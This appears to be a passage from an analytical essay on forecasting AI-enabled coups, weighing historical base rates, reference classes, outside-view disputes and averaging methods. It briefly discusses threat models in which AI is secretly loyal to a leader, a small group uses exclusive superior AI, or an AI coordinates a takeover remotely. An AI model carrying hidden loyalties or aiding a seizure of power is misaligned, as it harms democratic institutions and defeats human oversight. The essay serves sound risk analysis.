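If armies and ministries adopt AI this slowly, rulers will need soldiers and officials for decades, and historical base rates will stay relevant for about as long. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) accepts this view for the economy, where growth has been average and unemployment low, but considers AI's dangers abnormal because even developers don't know what a new system will be able to do.

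In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that they had never based their views about misuse on slow adoption. They point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to change how they work. They say the risk depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares.

Their distinction matters for coups. Two of Forethought's three risk factors, AI that is openly loyal to a leader and AI with a secret loyalty, become dangerous only after governments or armies adopt the systems, so slow adoption would delay the danger. A small group with sole access to a far superior system wouldn't need anyone else to adopt it, but the group would still have to build weapons or find machines to hijack, and building factories takes time. The historical rates are therefore likely to stay useful longest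 for armed seizures that depend on the regular army. They are probably less reliable for power grabs by elected leaders, who could use better propaganda and surveillance much sooner.

A forecaster who is unsure whether the old causes will persist can combine the two possibilities, where q is the chance that they do:

risk = q × (risk if they persist) + (1 − q) × (risk if they don't)

Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 90 percent chance (q) that the old causes persist, and that the 30-year risk is 2 percent if they do and 20 percent if they don't. The total risk is 3.8 percent. Replacing the 2 percent with Przeworski's estimate of 1 in 1.8 million a year makes the historical risk about a thousand times smaller, but the total falls only to about 2 percent, because the 10 percent chance that the causes don't persist still contributes 2 percentage points. An extremely low historical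 rate is therefore useful only to someone who is almost certain that its causes will last.

### Whether there are enough cases

About 500 coup attempts are enough to estimate a worldwide rate, but there are far fewer cases for questions closer to AI. Democratically elected leaders have attempted a few dozen self-coups, very few of them in rich democracies, and no company has taken over a rich democracy.

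In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when an event is rare, a forecaster's track record can't make up for a lack of past cases, because a habit of exaggerating small risks could go unnoticed forever. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If events of every probability are equally common, showing reliably that the first is better would take around 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and around a trillion with the Brier score.

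Those numbers are so large because the test mixes rare events with common ones. A test of only one kind of rare event is much more informative. For example, the table shows a single breakdown in 1,300 country-years of rich democracies, which is strong evidence against an average risk of 1 percent a year. So we can use history to identify exaggerated estimates of the ordinary risk, but not to test the factor by which someone multiplies that risk for AI.

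### The dispute over the "outside view"

People who start from past cases often say they are taking the outside view. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo complained that the phrase had come to cover too much. It originally meant forecasting from a reference class and ignoring the details of the case at hand, but Kokotajlo had heard people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounded like science fiction. Kokotajlo estimated that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

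Kokotajlo worries that people trust weaker forecasting methods because of a stronger one's good reputation. Philip Tetlock's research gives forecasters a reason to trust base rates, but not to trust a feeling that something is too strange to happen. Kokotajlo doesn't object to reference classes and asks only that people name the method they are using. Others defend using even a poor reference class, arguing that it keeps people from being carried away by a detailed story.

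Kokotajlo also separates reference classes from analogies, which have fewer cases and looser similarities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws such an analogy between a sudden AI takeover and Chile's 1973 coup, which ended 46 years of democratic rule, and suggests that an AI could coordinate something similar remotely. The case shows that a long period of democracy can end in a day, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens, since the paper picked Chile because its democracy fell, and the country was already in severe crisis.

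By this standard, Treisman's estimate of the yearly risk for the United States comes from a reference class, while comparisons with the East India Company are analogies. The argument that no company will overthrow a modern democracy because none ever has is closer to the science-fiction objection, since no company has yet had the means.

### Whether the probabilities should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay on human extinction is much harsher on forecasts than Kokotajlo is. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar cases, reasoning from a reliable theory, or pointing to a record of good judgment. They think all three fail for extinction caused by AI. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put that risk by 2100 at 3 percent and the median experienced forecaster put it at 0.38 percent, and months of argument changed few minds.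 They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on such numbers.

Seizures of power are a less extreme case than extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a scale that runs from coin tosses through car accidents to political upheavals, with extinction well beyond the end. Coups and breakdowns belong with the political upheavals, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting has proved valuable for those. A forecast about AI-enabled coups combines a measurable base rate with a multiplier for the effect of AI, which has no track record, so their criticism applies in full only to the multiplier.

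Forecasters have replied that someone who calls a risk negligible without giving a number has still made an estimate, just a vaguer one. Changes in a forecast can also be informative even when its level is doubtful. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on February 11, 2022, while commentators were still contradicting one another. The invasion came 13 days later. This is a good argument for forecasting whether a war will start soon, but a weaker one for forecasts on questions that may stay open for 30 years.

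A reader of AI as Normal Technology objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can conclude that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes reporting ignorance separately. For example, a die might have three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. The evidence directly supports a star on one face in six, so what Lohn calls the belief in a star is one in six. Up to four faces could have stars, so its plausibility is four in six. Someone who had to give a single probability might say one in three, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

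Davidson's 10 percent could likewise mean 10 percent support for the prediction of an AI-enabled coup and 90 percent against it. It could also mean 0.1 percent for, 0.9 percent against and 99 percent ignorance, since the ratio of for to against is the same. Davidson's doubts about the number suggest something closer to the second. Lohn's method distinguishes the two, but its three figures are still judgments, and a government still has to decide what to do.

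### Averages, mechanisms and thresholds

One compromise is to average several reference classes, but the result depends heavily on the method. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that simple averages mislead when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and a discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* considers the geometric mean of the odds as an alternative. (For three estimates, this means multiplying their odds together and taking the cube root.)

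The 30-year risk is about 2 percent for rich democracies, 60 percent for presidential ones and 77 percent for declining ones. The simple average of these is 46 percent, and the geometric method gives 33 percent. Adding Przeworski's estimate lowers the simple average to 35 percent and the geometric one to under 4 percent, because a single tiny estimate can greatly lower a geometric average.

The simple average suits a forecaster who thinks one of the reference classes is right but doesn't know which. The geometric mean suits independent estimates of the same quantity, but these estimates aren't independent because the classes share many countries. With either method, adding another class can change the answer, so the result still depends on the forecaster's choice of classes, though less visibly.

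Another compromise is to use history to understand mechanisms but not to supply base rates. Narayanan and Kapoor allow this, and much of what historians know about coups concerns mechanisms, such as the advantage of an incumbent who can give orders through the normal chain of command. But the same mechanism can have opposite results. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, recall that the Black Death made labour scarce across Europe and pushed up wages. Lords in the east used their power to cap workers' pay, while lords in the west did not, and feudalism weakened only in the west. A forecaster who knew that scarce workers gain bargaining power could have predicted the pressure on wages and still been wrong about what happened to feudalism in half of Europe. AI might make labour less valuable, and the political result could again depend on how those in power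 respond.

Some models combine a causal mechanism with numerical estimates. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* estimates how potential plotters weigh the benefits of joining a coup, then simulates a more democratic world. In the simulation, coups fall by about 7 percent, from 398 to 370, because plotters have less to gain from taking part. In principle, a researcher could use such a model to simulate a world in which plotters need fewer helpers. The paper doesn't present its own simulations as definitive, though, and simulating a need for fewer helpers would involve a far larger change than any in the data.

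A government may not need a precise figure. Marcus quotes a risk analyst who recommends first working out how high a probability would have to be to change a decision. Checking military AI for hidden loyalties is fairly cheap, so it might be worthwhile if the 30-year risk of a seizure of power were above 0.5 percent. A government with that threshold would run the checks whether the risk was 2 percent or 20. Banning autonomous weapons could leave a country weaker than its rivals, so that decision might depend on whether the risk was 2 percent or 20.
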